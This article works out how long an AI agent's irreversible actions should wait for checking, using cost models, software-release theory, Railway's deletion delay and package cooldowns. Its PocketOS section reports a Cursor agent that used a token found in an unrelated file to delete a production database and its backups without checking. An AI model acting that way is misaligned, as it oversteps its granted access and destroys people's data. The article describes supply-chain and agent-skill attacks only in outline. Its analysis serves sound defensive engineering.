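# How long an AI agent's consequential actions should wait for checking

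## Calculating how long to wait

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as sending messages, paying bills or deleting files. It can act faster than anyone can notice a mistake, and some of its actions are impossible to undo. Suppose an agent that pays a company's bills issues a transfer of $10,000, and the payment system keeps the money back for some hours in case somebody notices a mistake. That interval is a hold: the time between an agent issuing an action and the irreversible part of the action taking effect. Its best length depends on four quantities:

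- p, the probability that the action is wrong;
- L, the loss if a wrong action takes effect;
- F(t), the detection curve, which is the share of wrong actions that somebody or something has noticed within t hours, together with its slope f(t), the rate at which errors are coming to light at that moment;
- c, the delay cost, or what each hour of waiting costs in late fees, idle work or lost customers.

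Both costs include more than the amount on the invoice. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) addresses the same choice for a program awaiting release. It counts a lost business opportunity as part of the cost of waiting and customer dissatisfaction as part of the cost of releasing.

### The basic rule

Take a transfer that has sat in the hold for T hours without an alarm. Out of all transfers, a share pF(T) has already dropped out because somebody noticed an error, so a share 1 − pF(T) is still waiting. Errors are surfacing at a rate of p·f(T) an hour across the original transfers, which comes to p·f(T)/(1 − pF(T)) for each transfer still in the hold. Every error that surfaces saves L. One more hour therefore saves L·p·f(T)/(1 − pF(T)) on average and costs c. If the saving shrinks as time passes, the hold should end when the two are equal:

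L·p·f(T) / (1 − pF(T)) = c

The total expected cost is c times the average number of hours in the hold, plus L times p(1 − F(T)), the chance that an error gets through. Setting the derivative of this cost with respect to T to zero also gives the equation above.

When errors are rare the denominator is close to 1 and drops out. A further assumption makes the equation easy to solve: detection is exponential, meaning that an error nobody has noticed yet is equally likely to surface in the next hour however long it has already lain there. If the mean detection time is m hours, then f(T) = e^(−T/m)/m, and

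T = m·ln(pL/(cm))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If pL is no larger than cm, even the first hour of waiting costs more than it saves, and the best hold is zero.

Suppose 1% of the agent's transfers are wrong, each wrong one loses the full $10,000, and each hour of delay costs $2. With no hold, the expected loss is pL = $100 per transfer. If errors take 4 hours to surface on average, cm is $8, the ratio pL/cm is 12.5, its logarithm is 2.53, and the best hold is about 10 hours. By then, 92% of the wrong transfers have surfaced. Waiting costs about $20 and the remaining errors cost $8, so the hold cuts the expected cost per transfer from $100 to about $28. Using the full denominator instead of the simplified one lengthens the hold by about two minutes.

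Because of the logarithm, the best hold grows slowly as the amount at stake rises. For a $100,000 transfer, it would be about 19 hours, only 9 hours more. This is because the number of unnoticed errors shrinks by a constant proportion every hour. With a 4-hour mean, it falls to a tenth of what it was in 9.2 hours, which offsets a tenfold rise in the cost of each error.

The cost curve is also fairly flat around its lowest point. A 5-hour hold costs about $39 a transfer and a 20-hour hold about $41, compared with $28 at the optimum. Overestimating the stakes tenfold leads to a 19-hour hold and a cost of about $39. Underestimating them tenfold shortens the hold to less than an hour and raises the cost to about $82. An operator who knows p and L only to within a factor of two or three can still get a usable answer.

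The model is a simplified illustration with invented dollar figures. In the model, every alarm is correct, costs nothing to handle and arrives in time to stop the transfer. Real checks also stop some correct actions, and each false alarm takes up somebody's attention. The delay cost is the same every hour, although in practice waiting suddenly becomes expensive once an invoice is past due. Errors are assumed to be independent. The operator cares only about averages, which is reasonable for a firm making thousands of such payments but less so for one that a single loss could bankrupt.

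### When detection is slow

Slower detection calls for a longer hold, but only up to a point. In the table, p, L and c are as above and only the mean detection time changes.

| Mean detection time | Best hold | Wrong transfers caught | Expected cost per transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.3 hours | 99.5% | $3 |
| 4 hours | 10.1 hours | 92% | $28 |
| 18.4 hours | 18.4 hours | 63% | $74 |
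| 24 hours | 17.6 hours | 52% | $83 |
| 100 hours | none | 0% | $100 |

When detection is slower, it takes longer to catch any given share of the errors, which argues for more waiting, but each hour of waiting also catches fewer of them, which argues for less. At the start of the hold, waiting saves pL/m an hour, which here is $100 divided by the mean detection time in hours. With a 4-hour mean, the saving starts at $25 an hour, well above the $2 an hour that waiting costs. With a 50-hour mean, it starts at $2 an hour, and if detection is any slower, no wait is worthwhile. The best hold is longest when the mean detection time equals pL/(ec), here 18.4 hours. The hold is then also 18.4 hours, and no exponential detection process would justify holding this transfer longer.

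An action can be risky even when the best hold is zero. With a mean detection time of 100 hours, the transfer still carries an expected loss of $100, but waiting is a poor way to reduce it. Detecting errors sooner works better. Cutting the mean from 24 hours to 12, and adjusting the hold to match, saves about $25 a transfer. Earlier detection seems possible for agents. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents on long tasks, found that the first error in a run tends to come early and that accuracy at later steps never recovers from it. A monitor that checks only whether the whole task succeeds can't detect the error until the task has failed. The study recommends checking individual steps wherever they are easy to test.

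How often to run such checks is a related question with a different answer. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives that the best number of steps between checks is roughly √(v/ε), where v is the effort a check takes, measured in steps, and ε is the chance of an error at each step. If a check takes as much effort as 4 steps and one step in a hundred goes wrong, the agent should stop for a check about every 20 steps. This rule assumes that the agent can discard bad work and redo it, but a hold is for a step that nobody can redo.

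### The older theory of software release

Software engineers faced this trade-off decades before there were AI agents to supervise. More testing finds more faults before customers do, but it delays the release. Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, credit Okumoto and Goel (1980) with the first analysis of release policy in terms of cost and benefit.

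Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, set out how the 1980 result works. Faults turn up at random, and the expected number found by time t is a(1 − e^(−bt)), where a is the expected total and b is the rate at which each fault comes to light. Fixing a fault costs c₁ during testing and a larger sum c₂ after release, and testing itself costs c₃ per unit of time. Okumoto and Goel proved that the total cost is lowest at

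T = (1/b)·ln(ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃)

provided that ab is greater than c₃/(c₂ − c₁), and that otherwise the developer should release at once. (The answer also cannot exceed the life of the product.) Write p for a, 1/m for b, L for c₂ − c₁ and c for c₃, and this is the hold formula, including the case where the best wait is zero. The agent's transfer is a program with one hundredth of a bug in it.

Dalal and Mallows went further in 1988 by letting the tester learn along the way. They assumed that nobody knows how many bugs a module contains, that the average number varies from module to module, and that bugs surface independently of one another. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a short exposition with computer code, gives their rule for exponential detection. In the notation used for holds, testing should stop as soon as the number of bugs found so far, k, satisfies

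k ≤ (cm/L)·(e^(t/m) − 1)

Under this rule, testing stops when the estimated number of remaining bugs falls to cm/L. The estimate is based on k, the number found so far, because a share 1 − e^(−t/m) of all the bugs should have surfaced by time t. In the exposition's example, a simulated program has 1,250 bugs with a mean discovery time of 50 days, and a day of testing costs five times what an early catch saves. The rule stops testing on day 82, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 remaining, which is also the true number. If an early catch saved as much as a day of testing costs, testing would stop at about day 161.

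Dalal and Mallows also proved that testing for a fixed time is the best policy when the average number of bugs is known in advance and the number in each module follows a Poisson distribution, because the count so far then carries no information about what remains. Counting helps only when the tester is unsure how buggy this particular module is. Similarly, when a single transfer has a known error rate, the only new evidence during the hold is whether the alarm has been raised, and the formula already allows for its absence. Adjusting the hold in response to evidence helps when that evidence changes the estimate of p, the error rate. For example, if a reviewer finds that the agent has misread another invoice from the same batch, and the estimated error rate for the rest rises from 1% to 5%, the best hold increases from 10 hours to about 16.5.

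The direction of such adjustments does not depend on the exponential curve. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), which deals with early alerts for failing agent runs, proves that a higher penalty for delay never makes the best stopping time later, whatever form the incoming evidence takes. The proof assumes a policy that uses its information perfectly.

In practice, the curve has to be estimated while errors are still coming in, and early estimates can be badly off. In *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, Nagaraju and Fiondella replayed the record of a real project with 397 faults, refitting the Okumoto–Goel formula every 500 time units. The formula first indicated release at time 30,500, which would have cost 1.208 times the true minimum. Waiting until 51,000 would have brought the cost to within 0.3% of that minimum. This is one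 data set, and the right amount of extra waiting was clear only in hindsight, but the formula erred in the dangerous direction by indicating release far too early.

The shape of the detection curve matters at least as much as its speed. In *Discrete Optimal Testing/Maintenance Policy in a Software Development Project*, Rinsaka and Dohi fitted three detection curves to the same 41 weeks of data on 351 faults. With identical costs, the best testing period was 115 weeks under the discrete counterpart of the exponential curve, and 59 and 39 weeks under the two alternatives. The choice of curve can therefore change the answer threefold, even though the data may barely favor one curve over the others.

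The working day is probably the most common reason that detection during a hold doesn't follow the exponential curve. If the agent issues a transfer at 6 p.m. and nobody looks at it until 9 a.m., the detection curve is flat for 15 hours. An operator who compared only the next hour's saving with its cost would release the transfer immediately, even though holding it costs less overall. Waiting overnight costs $30, and the usual 10-hour hold after that brings the total to about $58, compared with $100 for releasing the transfer unchecked. Over a weekend, from Friday evening to Monday morning, the idle stretch is 63 hours and costs $126, so releasing immediately is better. For this transfer, the two options cost the same when the idle stretch is about 36 hours. The equation at the start of the section gives the right stopping time only once detection is under way and slowing down.

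### One hold or several

So far every transfer has looked the same, but agents take many different kinds of action. A fixed hold applies one waiting time to all of them, so it will be too long for some and too short for others. A tiered hold sets the wait in advance for each class of action.

This example keeps the delay cost at $2 an hour and the mean detection time at 4 hours. Routine actions make up 90% of the total and have an expected loss pL of $10, while dangerous actions make up 10% and have an expected loss of $1,000, so the average expected loss is $109. The best single hold for all actions is 4·ln(109/8), or about 10.4 hours, and it costs about $29 an action. With two tiers, routine actions wait 54 minutes and cost $9.80 each, while dangerous ones wait 19.3 hours and cost $46.60 each. The average cost is then about $13.50 an action, less than half that of the single hold.

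About 70% of that gain comes from not delaying routine work, and the rest from holding dangerous actions for longer. The routine tier hardly needs a hold, because releasing those actions immediately would cost $10 each instead of $9.80. The gain depends on how much the stakes vary between actions. If half the actions had an expected loss of $50 and half $100, tiers would save about 47 cents an action, and few operators would think that worth the work of defining the tiers.

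The main weakness of using tiers is that actions can be misclassified. A dangerous action misclassified as routine is held for 54 minutes, which catches only a fifth of the errors, so it costs about $802 instead of $46.60. Mistakenly holding a routine action for 19 hours costs an extra $29. If about 20% of dangerous actions are misclassified as routine, the tiers lose their entire advantage over the fixed hold.

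That break-even assumes that nobody notices the misclassification. An operator who knew that a fifth of the dangerous actions were being classified as routine could lengthen the routine hold to about 5.5 hours, which would bring the average cost to about $21, still below the fixed hold's $29. A tiered hold therefore needs occasional audits of its lowest tier. Actions also have to be classified by something the agent cannot easily get wrong, such as the amount of money or the system affected, and not by the agent's own description of them.

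### Errors that never surface

Many errors never become apparent, so an operator can't catch everything just by waiting long enough, even though the exponential curve rises to 100%. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) distinguishes silent agent failures, in which a command or a file edit appears to succeed but does the wrong thing, from failures that produce an error message and are easy to recover from. Ordinary error handling misses silent failures because it starts only after an error appears.

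If only a share s of errors ever surfaces, the formula becomes T = m·ln(s·pL/(cm)). With s at one half, the best hold in the running example drops from 10.1 hours to 7.3. The hold gets shorter, even though an operator who fears hidden errors may want to wait longer, because waiting catches only errors that would surface anyway. The hidden half costs $50 a transfer however long the hold lasts. Catching hidden errors requires a check that looks for them. *Look Before You Leap* tests lightweight guards of this kind, which inspect a command or an edit before it runs and turn a silent error into a visible failure.

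It is hard to say how large s is in practice. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* puts it low for software testing, which typically finds only a small fraction of errors. Testing seems to have found a larger share in the two projects that Huang and Lyu examined. In one, testers removed 328 faults in 19 weeks, out of 358 that were eventually found. In the other, they removed 136 in 21 weeks, and the total found had reached 188 after three and a half years. Neither total includes faults that nobody found.

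An operator who looks for errors only during the hold will underestimate m, because they will see only the errors that surface quickly. Suppose the true mean detection time is 24 hours and the hold is 10 hours. The errors found during the hold will have taken 4.7 hours on average to detect, and using that figure for m gives a best hold of about 11 hours. The 10-hour hold therefore looks about right, although the best hold is 17.6 hours. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* corrects for this in its estimates, and the correction needs little more than when each error was caught and how long the observation lasted. It is safer to keep recording errors long after release, as researchers have done for malicious software packages.

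### Errors that surface only after release

Some mistakes become visible because the action has taken effect, as when a supplier complains that the money went elsewhere or new code fails once real customers use it. *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on payments that agents make in batches, cites an audit of the City University of New York, where late reconciliation of the accounts led to a duplicate payment of $544. Somebody cashed the original check before the university stopped it, and the university never recovered the money. A hold helps with errors like these only if someone reconciles the accounts while the payment is still waiting.

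When an error found late can still be repaired, it is better in theory to release sooner and keep watching for problems. *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* compares stopping testing at release with continuing it afterwards. Continuing makes the best release date earlier and lowers the total expected cost. More bugs remain undetected at release, but customers experience fewer failures because testers find many of the bugs first. In Rinsaka and Dohi's exponential-type model, the best testing period also fell, from 115 weeks to 93, when faults surfaced three times as fast in use as in testing.

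In the hold formula, L should stand for the loss that remains after any repair. If the company could recover half of a misdirected transfer, the best hold would be 7.3 hours, the same as when half the errors never surface, because both changes halve the loss that waiting can prevent. For a deleted database with no backup, or a payment that the recipient has already spent, L is the full loss.

Being able to repair a product after release also affects when suppliers choose to release it. *Sell First, Fix Later* argues that a software vendor with a large market has reason to ship early and fix later, because a patch costs about the same to write whether a thousand or a million customers install it. In an earlier version by Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), which adds a competitor, the firm whose product is worth more to customers releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first,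 and spends more on patches. This isn't a market failure in their model, because a monopolist waits longer than is best for society, but that conclusion depends on patches working. A firm that offers AI agents under the same competitive pressure has the same reason to shorten the wait for checking, even when nobody can repair the agents' actions afterward.

### Bypass

The last complication is that people are tempted to bypass a hold that gets in their way, and the temptation grows with the length of the wait. They can send a payment through another system, pay somebody to advance the money, or switch the hold off. Some users of coding agents, which write and run software, do this with permission prompts, the requests to approve a command before it runs.

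A simple way to model this is to let the share of actions that still go through the hold be e^(−T/τ), where τ (the Greek letter tau) measures the users' patience in hours. With τ at 10 hours, a 1-hour hold keeps 90% of the actions and a 10-hour hold keeps 37%. The share of all errors that the hold catches is then

e^(−T/τ)·(1 − e^(−T/m))

The first factor falls as the hold gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the hold that catches the most errors:

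T = m·ln(1 + τ/m)

With a mean detection time of 4 hours and a patience of 10 hours, a 5-hour hold catches the most errors, 43%. The 10-hour hold from the basic formula catches about 34%, although the operator expected 92%. A hold of a little over 2 hours would catch as many errors as the 10-hour hold. If the aim is instead to minimize cost, and actions that bypass the hold incur no delay cost, the best length is slightly shorter, about 4.6 hours.

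The logarithm of 1 + x is always less than x, so the hold that catches the most errors is always shorter than τ, however slow detection is. An operator can therefore set an upper limit on the hold without any data on errors. If τ, the wait at which about a third of actions still go through the hold, is 10 hours, then any hold longer than 10 hours catches fewer errors than some shorter hold would.

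The exponential bypass curve is a guess. Real users may tolerate any wait up to some limit, then all start bypassing the hold when the wait exceeds it. The model also treats an action's chance of bypassing the hold as unrelated to its danger. If the actions that bypass it are mostly small and routine, little is lost. But if they are mostly large, urgent transfers, for which both delays and mistakes are most expensive, the average share of mistakes caught will overstate how much money the hold saves.

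## Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions

Railway hosts other businesses' software and databases. In March 2025 it began delaying project deletions by 48 hours, so that customers who deleted the wrong project on its dashboard could get it back. It later did the same for volumes, the virtual disks that store a database's contents. But when a program deleted a volume through Railway's API, the interface it provides for software, the deletion took effect immediately. On April 24, 2026, an AI agent used the API to delete the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles.

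### The PocketOS deletion

The company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume. To do that it needed an API token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Cursor took nine seconds to delete the production volume and the backups that Railway stored inside it, using a single command with no confirmation step.

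When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's account of its own behavior is weak evidence of what caused that behavior, but the deletion was not limited to staging.

Within 10 minutes of the deletion, Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post. Recovering the data took much longer. After more than 30 hours, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible, and the newest backup he could use was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

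The missing data came back on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Cooper as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once the two were in touch. Railway's explanation, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that it keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups, and that the agent's command had only made the backups look unavailable.

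Other customers had little reason to count on such a rescue. In *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum from the same spring, an employee wrote that the company did not keep automatic snapshots or backups of volumes. If the API had delayed the deletion, Crane could have canceled it himself minutes after the request.

### Why only the dashboard had a hold

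Railway introduced the hold because customers kept asking for help after deleting the wrong project, and staff could only sometimes reverse the deletion. Railway's *Changelog #0230* (2025) quotes some of their pleas. The API had developed separately, and Railway had let it keep running authenticated commands as soon as they arrived, which deployment scripts relied on.

Abdelwahab explains in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that when someone deletes a volume, the server checks that they are an administrator, marks the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. It then waits until someone cancels the deletion or the time runs out. But in the code that Abdelwahab published, a deletion runs immediately unless the request asks for a delay and identifies both the user and the set of changes it belongs to. Any route whose developers had not asked for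 the delay therefore went without it.

Railway knew about this gap. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, reported deleting the wrong one of two conflicting volumes through the API. An employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard and that the data was gone. Railway's documentation for programmers, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, also described API deletions as permanent.

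So people, who had to click through warnings, got two days to reconsider, while programs that could act in seconds got none. A delay that covers only one route works especially badly against agents. A person who knows only the dashboard will use it, but an agent that fails to do something one way will often try another, and it may take the unprotected route without intending to avoid the delay.

Within days of the incident, Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to volume deletions through the API, a change that Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on May 1. It also began delaying the deletion of the backups themselves. Abdelwahab describes the new rule as covering all deletes, but customers can lose data in ways that do not count as deleting a volume:

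- docrocket-mad (2026), in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for help 20 minutes after a database command had destroyed a company's bookings, customer list and financial records. The volume was intact, so the hold did not apply, and Railway could not reverse the command.
- muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, had replaced a volume by accident. The reply was that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but that nothing could be done about a wiped one. According to Railway's *Backups*, wiping a volume also deletes all its backups.
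- ebuka101, in *Accidental Deletions of live Environment*, asked for a restoration about 24 hours after an engineer had deleted a live environment, which is a complete running copy of a project. The company had read about the 48-hour window and assumed that it applied. It did not cover environments, and the deletion was final.

The last of these cases shows that a delay that applies to only some deletions can mislead people. A company that believes it has 48 hours to undo a deletion has less reason to pay for backups or to hurry.

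One way to cover more ways of deleting data is to let the original change at once but delay the changes to a copy. GitLab, which hosts software projects, keeps a copy of its production database that runs eight hours behind. If someone reports a mistaken deletion quickly enough, GitLab's *Deleted Project Restoration* instructs staff to recover the project from the delayed copy. This would also work for a destructive database command, because the command would not reach the copy for eight hours. Users would not have to wait for their changes to take effect.

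Railway also points agents toward staged changes, which collect proposed modifications, show the user what would be different, and take effect only when someone deploys them. The assistant built into Railway's dashboard stages every destructive operation. If nobody responds, a staged deletion never happens, whereas a held one goes ahead after 48 hours. Staging is therefore safer when nobody is watching the agent, though the work stops until somebody returns.

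Railway offers outside agents a server with a fixed set of tools, and it deliberately left destructive actions out of the first version (Railway, 2025). These limits would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the agent sent its command straight to the API with a token it had found. Crane complains that every Railway token carried full permissions. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. The API's delay now applies to volume deletions regardless of the token's permissions.

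### Is 48 hours long enough?

Railway has not explained how it chose 48 hours. The changelog that introduced the hold calls it a two-day timer but gives no reason for the length.

Two days is long enough to notice the sudden loss of a busy database. Crane noticed within 10 minutes. Two weeks earlier, thwu1 (2026) had reported a deletion by another coding agent 30 minutes after it happened, in *My claude code deleted the whole project, is it possible to recover*. That customer found no restoration email and no deleted project on the dashboard, and nobody in the thread worked out why. If detection always took minutes, even a one-hour delay would be long enough to catch most of these errors.

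Other losses take longer to notice. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data* (gcerdas16, 2026), a customer had deleted a project containing a client's online shop and asked for it back roughly a week later. An employee checked and found nothing left. The shop had about 88 products and seven registered users, so it probably had too little traffic for anyone to complain at once. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request* (shkumbin), the customer asked for the data back a few months after the deletion.

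The forum can't show what share of errors people notice within 48 hours. Customers who restore a project from the emailed link have no reason to post about it, so the threads are mostly about failures. They do show that some owners of production data notice an error only after the hold has ended.

The 48-hour delay can expire over a weekend. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday, the data is gone by the time staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later. The restoration email helps only if an administrator reads it over the weekend. A 72-hour hold would cover an ordinary weekend, and a week would cover most public holidays too.

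Many other services wait longer. The table draws on Akamai's *Delete a volume*, Neo4j's *Delete and restore projects*, Noer and Roth's *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale* (2024), and documentation from NetApp, AWS and Google Cloud.

| Service | What the customer deletes | Time before destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Akamai | Volumes, through the API | None |
| NetApp | Volumes | At least 12 hours by default |
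| Railway | Projects and volumes | 48 hours |
| Google Cloud | Stored files and their containers | 7 days by default; customers can choose 7 to 90 days or switch it off |
| AWS | Encryption keys | 30 days by default; customers must choose 7 to 30 days |
| Neo4j | Database projects | 30 days |

These products differ, and a delay can be common without being the right length. The best evidence for a particular length is in a Google chapter on how the company protects stored data. *Data Integrity* lists 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common choices. In Google's experience, the majority of account hijackings and data integrity problems are reported or detected within 60 days, so the company sees little reason to wait longer. That figure comes partly from consumer products such as Gmail, where an owner may not look at an old message for weeks, so a business database in daily use should need a shorter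 delay.

The chapter also distinguishes the sudden emptying of a database, which someone will probably notice quickly, from gradual loss, which the right person may not learn about for days. An agent that wrongly deleted a few records every night would cause gradual loss. Gmail runs programs daily to look for inconsistencies in its data, and its developers expect to learn of bugs that cause them within 24 hours. A 48-hour hold would leave a day to respond if checks like these were in place, but even a week might be too short without them.

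Railway keeps volume data for 60 days after a Hobby plan subscription ends, according to a reply to another customer, elsamky. So someone who runs out of credit has 30 times as long to recover a database as someone whose agent deletes it by mistake. A shorter hold on deletions makes some sense, because a person who asks for a deletion usually means it. But the 60-day period suggests that storage costs aren't the reason the hold is so short.

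A longer hold also appears worth its cost for valuable data, by a rough calculation. One Railway customer put the cost of a 116-megabyte volume at about $0.02 a month, or 17 cents a gigabyte. At that price, keeping a 100-gigabyte database for 30 days instead of two costs about $16 more. If losing the database would cost its owner $10,000, the rule for hold length supports the extra four weeks when at least one deletion in about 600 is a mistake discovered in those weeks. A database that took years to fill probably meets that threshold, while a volume that an agent created an hour ago for an experiment almost certainly doesn't.

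### What the delay costs

Waiting causes little inconvenience here because a deletion has two parts, and the user mostly wants the first. In soft deletion, as Google describes it, data immediately becomes unusable to everything except administrative tools and is destroyed later. A user who wanted the data out of the way gets that at once. A payment or a message has no equivalent first part, so a delay holds back what the user wanted. A supplier cannot spend money that is still on hold, and a customer cannot read a reply that the system hasn't sent.

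The first part also helps to expose mistakes. When data vanishes from a live system, the system breaks and somebody complains while the data still exists. Holding a payment produces no such warning. But soft deletion does not prevent the outage. PocketOS's customers would still have lost access to their records until Crane noticed and cancelled the deletion.

Noer and Roth calculate the storage cost of a hold as its length multiplied by the amount deleted and the price of storage. In their example, a customer stores a million gigabytes and deletes a tenth of that in a month. A seven-day hold adds about $460, or 2.3%, to the storage bill. By the same formula, a 30-day hold would add about 10% and a 90-day hold about 30%.

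The formula gives a much larger increase for short-lived data. A file deleted after one hour is charged for that hour plus seven days, which is 169 times the charge without the hold. Noer and Roth therefore suggest switching the hold off for temporary files that a customer could easily regenerate. Instaclustr, which manages databases for other companies, switched it off because its own backups already lasted seven days and its customers would have paid to store the same data for a second week.

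Railway's hold has caused more trouble by confusing customers than by adding to their storage bills. In August 2026, meirelon reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API confirmed a deletion but still listed the volume afterward. The confirmation didn't mention the hold, and the customer tried five methods before learning that the first had worked and the volume was in its 48-hour hold. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (2026) had the same problem and tried six methods, in a project that also contained a live production database.

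A script or an agent that checks whether its deletion worked could easily make the same mistake, and each retry could delete the wrong thing. As meirelon suggested, Railway could reply that the volume is queued for deletion and will remain for 48 hours.

A held volume can also block new work. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer could not reinstall a service because the old volume still counted toward a resource limit. In *Volume limit applied on <10 volumes*, an earlier customer, ddsna, hit a similar limit on the number of volumes, and Railway later fixed the problem. Excluding held volumes from these limits removes most of the inconvenience without weakening the protection.

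A service could instead let users end the hold early. Railway's original hold on projects included a "force delete" option, but volumes have no such option, and Railway told alfer-svg that even its staff could not shorten the wait. The fixed wait is annoying for users who are sure they want to delete a volume, but an agent holding a powerful token could use a force-delete command as easily as it used the original delete command.

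The law limits how long some deletions can be delayed. When somebody makes a valid request, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to erase that person's data without undue delay, and normally to tell them within a month what has been done. A 48-hour hold fits well within that month, but a 60-day hold would be hard to defend. Google also warns that long delays are impractical for systems that must guarantee destruction within a reasonable time. Blocking ordinary access during the hold reduces the privacy risk, but the data still exists and, according to Google, can still be accessed for administrative purposes such as legal discovery.

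## Waiting periods for new software packages

Programmers build most software out of packages, which are pieces of code that other people have written and published. A malicious package can copy the passwords and keys on a computer within seconds of being installed, and deleting it afterward doesn't undo the theft. Since 2025, most of the popular tools for installing packages have offered a waiting period, which developers call a cooldown. The tool refuses any version of a package that is younger than a set age, in the hope that somebody will expose a bad release first.

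### How a poisoned release spreads

Developers download packages from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. They often accept a range of versions instead of naming one. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) explains that a range lets the next installation bring in code that did not exist when the developer chose the package. Packages also depend on other packages, so a single application can contain thousands that its developers have never looked at. A lockfile records exact versions and keeps them fixed until somebody updates it. But many projects use an update bot, such as GitHub's Dependabot, that proposes new versions as they come out. Half of the organizations Datadog examined had used at least one package version within a day of its release.

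An attacker who steals the credentials of a popular package's publisher can reach many computers by uploading one new version. On March 24, 2026, attackers did this to LiteLLM, a package that lets programs call many different language models. They had obtained a publishing token through Trivy, a security tool compromised earlier in the same campaign. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them, and 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the latest version. The malware collected credentials, which can include the tokens needed to publish malicious versions of other packages.

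Cursor, the coding agent from the PocketOS incident, made one of those downloads. According to FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, Cursor installed a malicious version on an engineer's laptop six minutes after it appeared. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains that Cursor was starting an MCP server, a helper program that gives an agent access to a tool or data source. Cursor used uvx, a launcher that automatically downloads whatever the helper needs, and the helper needed LiteLLM but didn't specify a version. The engineer hadn't asked for LiteLLM, and nobody had tricked a language model.

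Checking an agent's tools when they are first installed doesn't solve this problem. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack that the security company SafeDep demonstrated in January 2026. The attack uses a skill, which is a bundle of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. The skill's script and the package it depends on are harmless at first, but the script doesn't specify which version of the package to use. Later the attacker publishes a malicious version, and the script fetches it the next time it runs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* points out that a reviewer could not have found the malware at installation because it did not exist yet.

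### How a cooldown works

A cooldown starts when somebody publishes a version. An agent that requests the package gets the newest version that is old enough, so it usually doesn't have to wait. It only goes without whatever the latest release would have added, which for most updates is close to nothing. Holding a payment is much more disruptive, because the agent has no earlier version to use in the meantime.

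Nesbitt's *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* tracks when package managers added waiting periods. The table shows when each tool could first enforce a wait of a chosen length.

| Tool | Used for | Cooldown available |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | Proposing updates in many languages | July 2025 |
| pnpm | Installing JavaScript packages | September 2025 |
| Yarn | Installing JavaScript packages | September 2025 |
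| uv | Installing Python packages | December 2025 |
| npm | Installing JavaScript packages | February 2026 |
| pip | Installing Python packages | April 2026 |

Pip had accepted a fixed cut-off date since January, but as Willison (2026) noted, users had to keep moving the date forward themselves.

An optional waiting period protects only people who know about it, and some tools now apply one automatically. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) announced a three-day wait for every project that had not chosen its own. pnpm made a one-day wait the default in version 11, but enforces it weakly. If pnpm still selects a version that is too new, by default it adds that version to a list of exemptions and continues. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, waits two hours before updating an extension, while the security company Snyk waits 21 days before proposing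 an upgrade and doesn't let customers change the wait.

A waiting period also protects only the installs that go through the tool enforcing it. Dependabot's cooldown delays only Dependabot's own proposals, so it would not have protected the FutureSearch engineer, whose copy of LiteLLM came through uvx. A machine-wide setting in uv, which includes uvx, should have blocked that copy. For this reason, PyPI recommends setting a three-day wait for the whole machine. Such a setting should also stop the delayed attack on agent skills, because the malicious version is new whenever the attacker publishes it.

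### How long bad releases stay up

A cooldown depends only on a version's age, so it protects the people who are waiting only if the registry removes the bad release before the wait ends. The detection curve therefore has to count removals rather than first detections. Reasonably precise times for five recent attacks are available from PyPI, Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*, Nx's *S1ngularity*, Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* and GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*.

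| Attack | First warning | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Chalk and debug, September 2025 | Not stated | About 2 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Axios, March 2026 | Before the release | About 3 hours |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes |
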